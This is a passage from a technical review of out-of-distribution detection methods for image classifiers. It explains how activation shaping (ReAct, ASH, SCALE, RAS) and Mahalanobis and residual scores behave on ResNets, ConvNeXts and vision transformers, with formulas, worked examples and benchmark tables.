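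OOD inputs also produce irregular features in networks that don't use batch-normalisation statistics stored from the training set. Sun and colleagues tested ImageNet networks with weight normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights, and group normalisation, which normalises groups of channels within a single input. Both networks still produced irregular features on OOD inputs, and ReAct still helped, cutting average FPR95 from 50.34% to 26.80% with weight normalisation and from 66.28% to 51.58% with group normalisation. They offered batch normalisation as one plausible explanation, but these results suggest a broader one, that a network's features are regular only on the kind of data it was trained on.

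### ASH and SCALE use the sum of the features

ASH, from Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, goes in nearly the opposite direction. It removes the smallest features instead of trimming the largest, and it needs no training data, because the threshold $t$ is a percentile of the single input's own features. Every version starts by setting all features below $t$ to zero. The versions differ in how they treat the surviving features:

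- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B sets them all to the same value, the sum of the original features divided by the number of survivors.
- ASH-S multiplies them by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the sum of the features before pruning divided by the sum after pruning.

SCALE, from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, uses the same factor as ASH-S but multiplies every feature by it and prunes nothing. In symbols, with $Q$ the sum of all features and $Q_p$ the sum of those above the threshold:

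$$r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}, \qquad Q = \sum_i h_i, \qquad Q_p = \sum_{h_i > t} h_i, \qquad f^{\text{SCALE}}(x) = W\,(e^{r} h) + b$$

The comparison below applies each rule to two inputs with the same sum, again using unit weights, a ReAct threshold of 2, and pruning that removes the lower half of the features.

| Edit | ID input (2, 2, 1, 1) | OOD input (5, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| ReAct | 6 | 3 |
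| ASH-P | 4 | 6 |
| ASH-B | 6 | 6 |
| ASH-S | 17.9 | 16.3 |
| SCALE | 26.9 | 16.3 |

The ID input spreads its total activation over many features, so pruning removes a third of it and $r$ is 1.5. The OOD input has all its activation in its top two features, so it loses nothing and $r$ is 1. The scaling factors are 4.48 for the ID input and 2.72 for the OOD input. In this example pruning alone makes separation worse, and all the improvement comes from scaling. ASH-B keeps the total unchanged, so it can't separate ID from OOD inputs when the head weights are equal. Its effect depends on which features survive and how the head weights them.

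Xu and colleagues argued that this also happens in real networks. They modelled the features as rectified Gaussians (normal distributions with negative values set to zero) and showed that if the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID features than for OOD features, $r$ is larger for ID inputs over some range of percentiles. On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, SCALE had a near-OOD AUROC of 81.36%, against 79.63% for ASH-S and 75.89% for the plain energy score. On far-OOD sets, SCALE and ASH-S were nearly tied (96.53% and 96.47%). Xu and colleagues chose the 85th percentile using OpenOOD's validation images, and AUROC declined at higher percentiles.

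Pruning alone can improve detection, so the criticism of it is too harsh. Djurisic and colleagues pruned 60% of a ResNet-50's features, changed nothing else, and cut average FPR95 from 58.41% to 50.32%. ASH-S, which also scales the remaining features, and ASH-B, which sets them all to one value, cut it to about 23%, so most of the gain comes from these added steps.

Guglielmo and Masana checked the condition on the means and standard deviations in the four main OpenOOD setups and found that it fails in three of them. It holds for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, whose OOD features have higher peaks than its ID features. In the three ResNet-18 setups (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200), the largest OOD features are on average weaker than the largest ID features. On CIFAR-10, ASH-S does much worse than the energy score on unedited features, with an FPR95 of 77.47% against 48.24%. But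 ASH-S still raised AUROC by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 3 points on ImageNet-200, so the condition doesn't predict every case.

### Signed features break the scaling factor

The sum $Q$ is a sensible quantity when no feature is negative. Pruning can then only reduce the total, so $r$ is at least 1 and $e^r$ is at least $e \approx 2.72$. Vision transformers apply layer normalisation just before the head. This centres the features on zero, so before the learned gains and biases are applied, they add up to exactly zero for every input.

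Take the normalised vector (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). Its sum is 0, and the sum of its top two entries is 1.79. So $r = 0/1.79 = 0$, and $e^0 = 1$. Any other layer-normalised vector gives the same factor of 1, whether the input is ID or OOD. Three predictions follow for such a network:

- SCALE multiplies by 1 and becomes the plain energy score.
- ASH-S becomes ASH-P, since only the pruning is left.
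- ASH-B replaces the surviving features with zero, so every input gets the same logits and the detector is at chance.

The learned gains and biases move the sum away from zero, but this does not help. If the bias is −0.1 for each of the four features, the sum is −0.4, $r$ is −0.25 and the factor is 0.78, so the scaling meant to amplify the features shrinks them.

Guglielmo and Masana tested all of these detectors on five ImageNet networks, tuning the detectors' settings on held-out OOD images. The table gives AUROC averaged over the OpenOOD test sets. EfficientNet-B0 and the two ConvNeXts are convolutional networks. RAS, in the last row, is the fix that Guglielmo and Masana propose.

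| Detector | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.03 | 76.76 | 69.36 | 59.36 | 72.35 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 84.27 | 77.87 | 80.85 | 79.12 |
| ASH-P | 85.44 | 63.24 | 31.68 | 16.89 | 22.32 |
| ASH-B | 88.75 | 47.50 | 31.01 | 65.33 | 52.57 |
| ASH-S | 89.68 | 56.18 | 32.59 | 26.86 | 22.68 |
| SCALE | 90.42 | 59.05 | 60.10 | 65.22 | 68.64 |
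| RAS | 86.55 | 83.78 | 83.31 | 84.86 | 81.48 |

The ViT column matches the three predictions well. ASH-S and ASH-P are within half a point of each other, ASH-B is close to chance, and SCALE is a few points below the energy score. ConvNeXt-B matches less closely. Its ASH-S score is ten points above ASH-P, and ASH-B is well above chance. The learned gains and biases are the most likely causes.

Pruning alone performs very badly on signed features. On a ResNet, the smallest features are at or near zero, so removing them loses little information. On a ViT, the smallest features are the most negative ones, and a large negative feature multiplied by a negative weight is strong evidence for a class. With weights (1, 1, −1, −1), the normalised vector above has a logit of 3.58, and pruning its lower half reduces that to 1.79. This explains why pruning destroys information, but not why the AUROC falls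 to 22%, far below chance.

ReAct has a milder problem: it caps high feature values but leaves negative ones unchanged. Suppose an OOD input has features (0, 0, 0, −5) and the last weight is −1. The logit is 5, and no positive threshold changes it. There may also be little for ReAct to clip. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) found in *CORE* that a ViT's features are spread symmetrically, without the isolated OOD spikes they saw in a convolutional network.

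Still, ReAct leaves most values unchanged, so it rarely harms detection as ASH does. It improved the energy score on all five networks in the table, by about 7 points on the ViT. The sharp drop that Zhang and colleagues reported for ReAct on transformers is relative to its unusually good ResNet-50 result.

### Convolution is not the dividing line

ASH-S reaches only 26.86% on ConvNeXt-B, about as bad as on the ViT, even though ConvNeXt has no attention. Attention therefore doesn't explain all of the failures. ConvNeXt does borrow layer normalisation from transformers, along with the GELU activation function, a smooth relative of the ReLU that lets small negative values through.

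EfficientNet-B0 uses convolutions and batch normalisation, like a ResNet, but its activation function, SiLU, also lets small negative values through. ASH-S raises AUROC by more than 5 points on ResNet-50 and lowers it by 20 on EfficientNet-B0. The layer-normalisation argument doesn't apply to EfficientNet-B0, since nothing forces its features to sum to zero. But if the pruned values have a negative sum, $Q_p$ is larger than $Q$ and the factor $r$ drops below 1, so the guarantee behind ASH-S and SCALE no longer holds.

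The 44-network comparison by Müller and Hein gives similar results. ASH-S has an average FPR95 of 99.5% on ConvNeXt-B and 99.4% on EfficientNetV2-S. Both networks are convolutional, so ASH can fail without attention. ASH-S does better on a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k with its original recipe, but its 62.6% is still far worse than the energy score's 30.7%. Neither comparison includes a transformer with non-negative final features, so whether ASH would work on one is unknown.

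### Two ResNet-50s, two opposite results

Non-negative features don't guarantee success either. Müller and Hein tested ReAct on two ResNet-50s, and its FPR95 was 42.1% on the one trained contrastively and 99.4% on the other. According to their appendix, the second network, which has an accuracy of 80.9%, uses the second-generation torchvision weights (`resnet50.tv2_in1k`). The newer recipe for these weights adds label smoothing and mixup, among other changes. The table lists both networks alongside deeper ResNets of the same generation and a few other networks.

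| Network | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 47.3 | 42.1 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50, torchvision second generation | 95.9 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| ResNet-101, torchvision second generation | 82.8 | 99.6 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-152, torchvision second generation | 82.1 | 99.5 | 80.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 90.9 | 86.9 | 99.5 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 71.0 | 58.7 | 99.4 |
| SwinV2-S | 68.1 | 62.1 | 99.9 |

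ReAct has a higher false positive rate than a random score (95%) on all three second-generation ResNets. On the ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, its clipping raises the energy score's false positive rate by about 17 points. By contrast, ASH-S is slightly better than the energy score on those two networks and clearly better on the second-generation ResNet-50, though its false positive rate there is still high, at 80.3%. It is useless on the three networks with signed features.

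The clipping threshold is one possible cause of ReAct's failure. Müller and Hein set it at the 99th percentile of training features for every network and did not retune it. But this setting clips only the top 1% of values, and it gave Sun and colleagues a 14-point improvement on their ResNet-50, which had an accuracy of about 75%. On the second-generation weights the same setting does harm, which suggests that the largest values there help to identify ID images. Turning clipping off would only bring back the energy score's 95.9%, so retuning could make ReAct work only if some other threshold did far better than both the 99th percentile and no clipping.

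Even on the contrastive ResNet-50, the average gain from activation shaping comes entirely from the far-OOD sets, which are easier to detect. On those three sets, ReAct cut FPR95 from 33.9% to 25.0% and ASH-S cut it to 20.0%. On the near-OOD sets, ReAct made no difference (67.7% against 67.5% for the energy score), and ASH-S was worse, at 71.5%.

### Repairs, and whether they need OOD data

If training is an option, the network can be adapted to the detector. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ten epochs with a method they call ISH, which multiplies the features by the SCALE factor only when computing updates to the head's weights. SCALE's near-OOD AUROC rose from 81.36% to 84.01%. Ten extra epochs of ordinary training raised it to 82.67%, so about half of the gain comes from training longer. ISH doesn't train on OOD images, but SCALE's percentile still has to be chosen.

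Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), from Guglielmo and Masana, leaves the network alone and has no setting to tune. It works as follows:

1. Take the penultimate features of some ID images. Sort the features of each image by size, and average the sorted lists. This gives a reference profile: the typical largest value, the typical second largest, and so on.
2. For a new input, rank its features. Replace the largest with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second, and so on down.
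3. Pass the result through the head and compute the energy score.

RAS keeps the order of an input's features but discards their sizes. Suppose the profile is (2, 2, 1, 1) and a class has weights (1, 1, 0, 0). An ID input (2, 2, 1, 1) scores 4 before and after RAS. An OOD input (5, 0, 1, 0) scores 5 before RAS, higher than the ID input. RAS turns it into (2, 1, 2, 1), which scores 3, because the feature that was 5 now has the same value as the other top-ranked feature. The method works the same way for positive and negative features.

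Guglielmo and Masana tested eight combinations of dataset and network. RAS has the lowest FPR95 in seven of them, even though the competing methods' settings were tuned on OOD images, and the best AUROC in five. Only the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k is an exception on both metrics, and there SCALE's AUROC is almost 4 points higher. So RAS loses some performance on the network where shaping works best and gains a lot on the others. It changes classification accuracy by at most about 0.2 points and needs only a few unlabelled ID images, which can come from outside the training set.

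RAS also casts doubt on ReAct's premise that the problem is activations that are too high. Guglielmo and Masana split RAS into two parts, one that only lowers values above the profile and one that only raises values below it. On ImageNet-1k, each part alone improved AUROC by about 2 points, and the two together improved it by 2.86. Most of the improvement came from narrower score distributions. The average energy scores of ID and OOD images moved slightly closer together, but the spread of the ID scores fell from 4.38 to 3.12. On CIFAR-10, however, RAS lowered AUROC by 3 points for OOD images of house numbers.

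*AdaSCALE* (2025) modifies SCALE by choosing the pruning percentile separately for each input. It perturbs the input slightly and measures how much the largest features change, since they change much more for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. It then sets the percentile so that likely ID inputs get more scaling. This requires an additional backward pass per image. On a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with ISH, AdaSCALE's FPR95 is lower than SCALE's by about an eighth on near-OOD sets and a fifth on far-OOD sets. However, SCALE's near-OOD AUROC in that experiment is 76.41%, far below the 84.01% that Xu and colleagues reported with ISH, so the baseline is uncertain.

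Guglielmo and Masana compared two versions of AdaSCALE with RAS. The better version has an AUROC of 82.43% on ViT-B/16, against 68.64% for SCALE and 81.48% for RAS. On ResNet-50 it reaches 91.62%, higher than any detector in the table above. Unlike RAS, however, AdaSCALE has settings to choose. It also shares SCALE's weakness on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where its two versions have FPR95s of 65.91% and 85.03%, against 48.24% for the energy score and 40.16% for RAS.

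## Why do Mahalanobis scores excel on some vision transformers and fail on others?

Negative features break ASH and SCALE on transformers, but they don't affect the Mahalanobis score in the same way because it measures how far a feature vector lies from the class means and never adds the features up. It still does badly on some transformers. On the NINCO test set, Müller and Hein found that it accepts 31.3% of the OOD images on a ViT-B/16 trained with the augreg recipe and 58.2% on SwinV2-B, a newer version of the Swin transformer, even though SwinV2-B is the better classifier (87.1% accuracy against 84.5%).

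### From class means to a distance

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis score in 2018. It assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, with a separate mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. Each $\mu_c$ is the average of that class's training features. $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the differences between the training features and their class means, pooled over all classes. It is the same matrix as the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ in the definition of neural collapse.

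For a new input with $D$ features $h$, the log of the probability density under class $c$ is

$$\log p(h\mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_c(h) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| - \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi, \qquad d_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

The last two terms are the same for every class, because the classes share $\Sigma$. The class with the highest density is therefore the one with the smallest distance $d_c$, and the score is minus that distance:

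$$S_{\text{Maha}}(h) = -\min_c d_c(h)$$

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes is as much a practical necessity as an assumption about the features. For ViT-B's 768 features, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and ImageNet-1k has only about 1,280 images per class to estimate them from. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, more than the number of images in a class, so the covariance matrix of a single class could not be inverted. Pooling the classes gives 1.28 million images to estimate one matrix.

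The distance is easier to understand along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the perpendicular directions in which the ID features vary independently of one another. If $a_i$ is the deviation from the class mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance there, then

$$d_c(h) = \sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The Mahalanobis score is most sensitive to directions in which ID images vary least, whether or not the classifier uses them. A deviation of 1 adds 25 to the squared distance along a direction with variance 0.04, but only 0.25 along a direction with variance 4.

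Which feature-space directions make the Mahalanobis score work best depends on the network. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) recomputed the score using only some of the directions. Some transformers reached their best FPR95 with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. On a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the best result came mainly from low-variance directions.

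### Subtracting a background Gaussian

The score has a known weakness on near-OOD inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative Mahalanobis score as a remedy. It subtracts $d_0$, the distance to one Gaussian for all the ID features together:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(h) = -\min_c\,\bigl[d_c(h) - d_0(h)\bigr]$$

Apart from a constant, this is twice the log of a ratio of two densities, one under the best class and one under the "background" of all classes together. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) shows that it also approximates the output of an older statistical model, which always leaves some probability that a new point belongs to an unseen class. On CIFAR-10 the two gave identical AUROCs to two decimals.

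The global covariance is the within-class covariance plus the spread of the class means. Along any direction in which the class means do not differ, the class and global Gaussians are therefore the same, and subtracting the global distance cancels that direction's contribution. In the earlier two-class example, the OOD input at (2, 3) lay directly above the mean of class A. Its distance is 9/0.5 = 18 to class A and 18 + 4/4.5 = 18.9 to the global Gaussian, so its relative distance is −0.9. The mean of class A also has a relative distance of −0.9, so the relative score cannot separate the two points, although the plain score separates them easily, with distances of 18 and 0.

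Discarding that information can still help, because it is mostly noise for ID images. Over 768 Gaussian directions, the squared distance of an ID image has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of 39. If a near-OOD image lies five standard deviations out along one direction, that adds about 25 to its squared distance, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Cancelling directions unrelated to the classes makes the remaining signal easier to detect.

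On this account, the relative score should help with near-OOD inputs and hurt with far-OOD ones, as it does on the second-generation torchvision ResNets in Müller and Hein's grid. On the ResNet-50, it cuts the near-OOD FPR95 from 75.5% to 64.6% but raises the far-OOD FPR95 from 32.2% to 61.2%. The pattern is the same on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. These networks have 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,049 directions cancel in the relative score. ViT-B has fewer features than classes, so it may have no such directions. This fits the earlier results for the torchvision ViT-B/16, where the relative score was only about one point better than the plain one on near-OOD sets and level with it on far-OOD sets.

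### Features that are not Gaussian

Müller and Hein traced the failures on networks like SwinV2-B to the Mahalanobis score's assumptions that each class's features follow a Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance.

Nearly all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian have about the same length. If a network's 1,024 features were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, almost every feature vector would have a length between 30 and 34. Müller and Hein proved a version of this for any mean and covariance. They drew artificial features from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B and compared their lengths with those of the real training features. The artificial lengths hardly varied, while the real ones differed a lot both between and within classes, with many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. On the augreg ViT, the feature lengths roughly matched the Gaussian model.

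To check the shared covariance, they measured how far each class's variance deviates from the shared variance, as a fraction of the shared variance, then squared this deviation and averaged it over all directions and classes. The result was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B (a ViT with a different training recipe) and 0.05 for the augreg ViT. The square roots of these values imply that a typical class's variance is off by about 51% on SwinV2-B and 22% on the augreg ViT. Sampling error in a variance estimated from 1,280 Gaussian samples would give only about 0.0016, so the classes differ by more than chance explains, even on the augreg ViT.

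Linderman and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different test. They compared the covariance matrices of all pairs of ImageNet classes on the torchvision ViT-B/16 and found them further apart than matrices simulated under a single shared covariance. They also found that a class whose variance is above average in one direction tends to be above average in nearly every direction. The classes seem to differ mostly in overall scale, as you would expect if some had longer and more scattered feature vectors than others.

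### Short feature vectors look familiar

On SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance closely follows the length of the feature vector. Inputs with short vectors get small distances, so they pass as ID even when they are OOD. Müller and Hein saw the same correlation on a ConvNeXt and on a ViT pretrained with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, but not on the augreg ViT.

For example, suppose a network has three features and two equally large classes. Class A has mean (1, 0, 0), and its third feature has a standard deviation of 0.2. Class B has mean (0, 10, 0), and its third feature has a standard deviation of 2. The shared standard deviation of the third feature is then 1.42, which is far too wide for A and too narrow for B.

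| Input | Distance in its nearest class's own standard deviations | Distance in shared standard deviations | Distance after scaling to unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD input at (1, 0, 1) | 5 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Genuine member of B at (0, 10, 3) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

With the shared covariance, the OOD input looks more familiar than the genuine one. Dividing every vector by its length gives both classes a standard deviation of about 0.2 on the third feature, and the order becomes correct. (The last column uses the third feature alone.)

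Müller and Hein tested the effect directly by scaling the features of the OOD images by a constant and leaving the ID features unchanged. On SwinV2-B, the detector accepted no OOD images when their features were doubled in length and all of them when the features were halved. It also accepted the zero vector, which contains no information about any image.

This also explains a failure that Bitterwolf and colleagues had reported. They tried 17 synthetic "unit tests", such as noise and single-colour images, which any detector ought to flag. The Mahalanobis score failed 10 of them on SwinV2-B and 14 on the CLIP ViT, counting an FPR95 of 10% or more as a failure. It failed because such images produce weak activations and hence short feature vectors. The photographs in NINCO often had longer feature vectors than ID images, so flagging images with short vectors would not work either.

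### Scaling to unit length

The fix, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert_2}$$

The class means and covariance must then come from the scaled training features. On SwinV2-B, this scaling lowers the class-variance deviation from 0.26 to 0.12 and the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also removes every unit-test failure on both SwinV2-B and the CLIP ViT.

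Scaling also changes which ID images the detector wrongly rejects. The rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and from 728 afterwards. If the detector rejected 5% of the ImageNet validation images at random, they would come from about 920 classes. So the errors are still concentrated in some classes, but the shared covariance fits better.

Scaling lowered the average FPR95 across all 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9%, with the largest improvement on the contrastive ResNet-50. The relative score improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9%, perhaps because both fixes remove some of the same nuisance variation, though Müller and Hein did not test that explanation.

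Three networks got worse with scaling. Two are the base and large augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, whose FPR95 rose by 2.6 and 2.9 points. Their feature lengths were already regular, so scaling had little to correct and seems to have discarded some useful information. The tiny and small augreg ViTs improved by 7.5 and 5 points. The third network that got worse is the second-generation ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. It improved on near-OOD sets but worsened by more on far-OOD sets.

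### Giving each class its own covariance

If the shared covariance is wrong, one alternative is to estimate a separate covariance for each class. Linderman and colleagues did this, but pulled each estimate towards the shared matrix, with a strength learned from the training data. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes with 5,000 training images each, their method had a higher AUROC than the relative score on both near-OOD (90.63% against 89.83%) and far-OOD inputs (93.50% against 92.42%).

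On ImageNet-1k with the torchvision ViT-B/16, estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class gave a near-OOD AUROC of only 70.66%, against 80.03% for the relative score, because there are too few images per class to estimate a thousand 768 by 768 matrices. A simpler version, which only estimates variances and an overall scale for each class, makes less accurate assumptions but has far fewer parameters. It reached 80.98% on near-OOD inputs but lost almost two points on far-OOD ones.

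### Using the distances to all classes

The Mahalanobis score keeps only the smallest of its 1,000 distances. Kim and Yoon use the others as well. As they had observed, an ID image tends to lie close to one class mean and far from all the rest, so its distances vary a lot between classes. Their MahaVar score adds this variance to the score on unit-length features:

$$S_{\text{MahaVar}}(h) = -\min_c d_c(\hat h) + \alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_c\bigl[d_c(\hat h)\bigr]$$

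Suppose there are four classes. An ID image has distances 4, 12, 12 and 12, and an OOD image has distances 4, 6, 7 and 7. The Mahalanobis score is −4 for both. The variances of the distances are 12 and 1.5, so adding $\alpha = 0.1$ times the variance changes the scores to −2.8 and −3.85, and the ID image now scores higher.

MahaVar lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 47.42% to 44.74% and raised the average AUROC from 87.75% to 88.64% across a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B. The AUROC gain was 1.2 points on both the ResNet and the Swin but only 0.3 on the ViT. Kim and Yoon attribute the ViT's smaller gain to ViT-B having too few features to space 1,000 class means evenly. Their proof that ID images have the higher variance assumes this even spacing.

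The variance performs poorly on its own, with an AUROC of 59.91%, but adding it to the unscaled Mahalanobis score raised the AUROC from 80.24% to 86.76%. That recovers most of what the score loses when the features aren't scaled. The combined score requires choosing a setting, $\alpha$, which Kim and Yoon tuned on OOD validation images, and the best value was different for each network.

### Predicting the score from ID features

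Janiak and colleagues found that the product of two quantities, computed from ID features alone, predicts how well Mahalanobis scores work on a given transformer.

The local intrinsic dimension, $m$, is the number of directions in which the features spread out around a typical point. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie on a line, quadruples it if they lie on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by $2^m$ in $m$ dimensions. The estimate of $m$ uses the distances to the 50 nearest neighbours.

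The spectral slope, $s$, describes how quickly the within-class variances shrink from the largest to the smallest. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to their logarithms. Variances of 8, 4, 2 and 1 have a slope of −0.69, and variances of 8, 1, 1/8 and 1/64 have a slope of −2.08.

Across their transformers, a lower $m|s|$ was associated with a lower FPR95 for both the plain and the relative score. The eigenvector formula explains why the slope matters. Two ID images can both lie at a plain distance of 1 from their class mean but have Mahalanobis distances of 0.25 and 25, depending on the direction of their deviations. A steeper slope allows larger differences of this kind, which spread out the ID scores, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must be looser. Janiak and colleagues confirmed part of this by randomly rotating the deviations, which preserved their lengths but substantially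 changed the variation due to direction.

They also turned the measure into a tuning method. Instead of leaving the features alone or scaling them to unit length, they allow anything in between or beyond:

$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}}$$

This keeps the direction of the vector and changes its length from $r$ to $r^{1-\beta}$. For two vectors of lengths 4 and 9, $\beta = 0$ changes nothing, $\beta = 0.5$ gives lengths 2 and 3, and $\beta = 1$ makes both lengths 1. With $\beta = 2$ the lengths become 1/4 and 1/9, which reverses their order. The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and test sets and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates the differences in length.

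To choose $\beta$ without OOD images, Janiak and colleagues compute $m|s|$ for values of $\beta$ between −2 and 2 and look for the most pronounced peak or dip. The rule is based on their finding that, across networks, a low $m|s|$ goes with better detection. Within one network, however, the curve usually has a peak, and the rule then picks the $\beta$ with the highest $m|s|$. They acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not hold within one. The rule is best seen as a heuristic that works fairly well.

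The gains from choosing $\beta$ are small. Over 12 transformers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, the average FPR95 was 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$, 36.0% with unit-length features and 37.2% with the original ones. Across all 21 networks tested, the chosen $\beta$ beat both fixed options on 10. It was worse than both on the large EVA-02, a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images (40.2% against 37.8% and 37.0%). Its main benefit is avoiding the harm from unit-length scaling on the augreg ViT-B, where its FPR95 was 35.8%, practically the same as with the original features (35.7%) and better than with unit-length ones (38.7%).

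Müller and Hein measured 25.7% for the plain score on nominally the same augreg network, ten points lower. They also report a higher accuracy for the network (84.5% against 78.5%), so the two groups may have processed the images or features differently. The ten-point difference is much larger than the average gain from tuning $\beta$.

### Transformers with regular features

The table compares six versions of ViT-B/16 from Müller and Hein's grid by their average FPR95 over the five OpenOOD test sets. It also gives the class-variance deviation of the original features for the four versions where they report it. MIIL is another training recipe for ImageNet-21k, and "augreg2" is a second fine-tuning of the augreg network.

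| ViT-B/16 version | Accuracy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Class-variance deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, augreg | 84.5 | 25.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet-21k, original recipe | 81.8 | 30.9 | 27.5 | – |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-12k | 86.2 | 43.2 | 28.1 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet-21k, MIIL | 84.3 | 47.1 | 30.4 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet-1k only, augreg | 79.2 | 49.6 | 48.0 | – |
| ImageNet-21k, augreg2 | 85.1 | 54.2 | 38.2 | 0.14 |

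Across versions of the same architecture, the plain Mahalanobis score accepts about twice as many OOD images on the worst version as on the best. The clearest comparison is between augreg and augreg2, which started from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint and differed only in the learning rate and augmentation of the final fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. Augreg2 classifies slightly better, but its feature lengths vary much more and its FPR95 is 28.5 points higher.

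The score also works on some networks without attention. On ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the plain score has an FPR95 of 25.0%, better than on any ViT-B/16 in the table. So when Mahalanobis scores do well on a transformer in a benchmark, it is because that network's features are regular enough for a Gaussian model, not because it is a transformer.

Class-variance deviation, a measure of that regularity, is a poor predictor of FPR95, with a correlation of only about 0.1 across the eleven networks for which Müller and Hein report both. ConvNeXtV2-B, for example, has a deviation of 0.23, almost as high as SwinV2-B's, but its FPR95 is 16.6 points lower. The deviation helps explain why scaling improves a particular network, but it does not predict which of the eleven do well with the plain score.

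## When do residual and norm scores separate unfamiliar inputs?

Residual scores are cruder than the Mahalanobis score. They ignore the feature directions in which ID images vary most and measure the size of an input's feature vector in the remaining directions, regardless of which class the input resembles.

### From a residual to a virtual logit

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds the residual to the classifier's own evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, compute it as follows:

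1. Move the origin of the feature space to $o = -W^{+}b$, where $W$ holds the head's weights, $b$ its biases and $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse. Measured from $o$, the features give the logits without any bias term.
2. Take the ID training features, measured from $o$, and find the $D$ perpendicular directions along which they are largest. These directions span the principal subspace.
3. For a new input, subtract the part of its feature vector that lies in this subspace. What remains is the residual $r(x)$, and its length is the plain residual score.
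4. Multiply the length by a constant $\alpha$, the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length. The result is the virtual logit, which is on average as large as the largest real one.
5. Append the virtual logit to the real logits as if it belonged to an extra class, and apply the softmax. The probability of the extra class is the ViM score.

That probability is higher for OOD inputs. With the sign flipped, so that ID inputs score higher, the same ranking comes from a simpler formula:

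$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)} - \alpha\,\lVert r(x)\rVert$$

The first term is the energy score. ViM is therefore the energy score with a penalty for leaving the principal subspace.

In the earlier two-class example, ID features vary most along the horizontal axis, so with $D = 1$ the residual is the distance from that axis. Suppose the head has weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and no bias. The training points have an average largest logit of 2 and an average residual of 0.5, so $\alpha$ is 4. An ID input at (2, 1) and the OOD input at (2, 3) both have logits 2 and −2 and an energy score of 2.02. Their virtual logits are 4 and 12, which gives ViM scores of −1.98 and −9.98.

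### Counting the directions left over

Neural collapse suggests what dimension the principal subspace should have. The centred means of $C$ classes add up to zero, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. If collapse were complete, every ID feature would equal its class mean, and the centred ID features would have no component outside that span.

On a ResNet-50, that leaves at least 1,049 directions along which only unfamiliar inputs could move. These are the same directions that cancel in the relative Mahalanobis score. Under self-duality, the classifier weights span the same 999 directions as the class means, so movement along the remaining directions would not change the logits. Wang and colleagues set $D$ to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features, which is consistent with the 999 directions because measuring from $o$ instead of the overall mean can add one.

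The count doesn't work for ViT-B/16, because the class means can span its whole 768-dimensional feature space, so collapse leaves no directions over. A residual exists there only because someone picks a cut-off $D$. Wang and colleagues pick 512, which leaves the 256 directions in which ID images vary least. ID images still vary in these directions, so on a ViT the residual works like a rough Mahalanobis score that drops the high-variance directions and weights the others equally. The shift of origin is also only approximate, because 768 numbers can't in general cancel 1,000 biases. For such networks, Wang and colleagues suggest any $D$ between a third and two thirds of the number of features, and they found that performance changed little over a wide range.

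### Which inputs leave the subspace

Wang and colleagues tested the residual alone, the energy score alone and ViM on two ImageNet classifiers. One was BiT, a ResNet-101 variant with group normalisation, trained only on ImageNet-1k. The other was a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The table gives AUROC on two of their four OOD sets and the average over all four.

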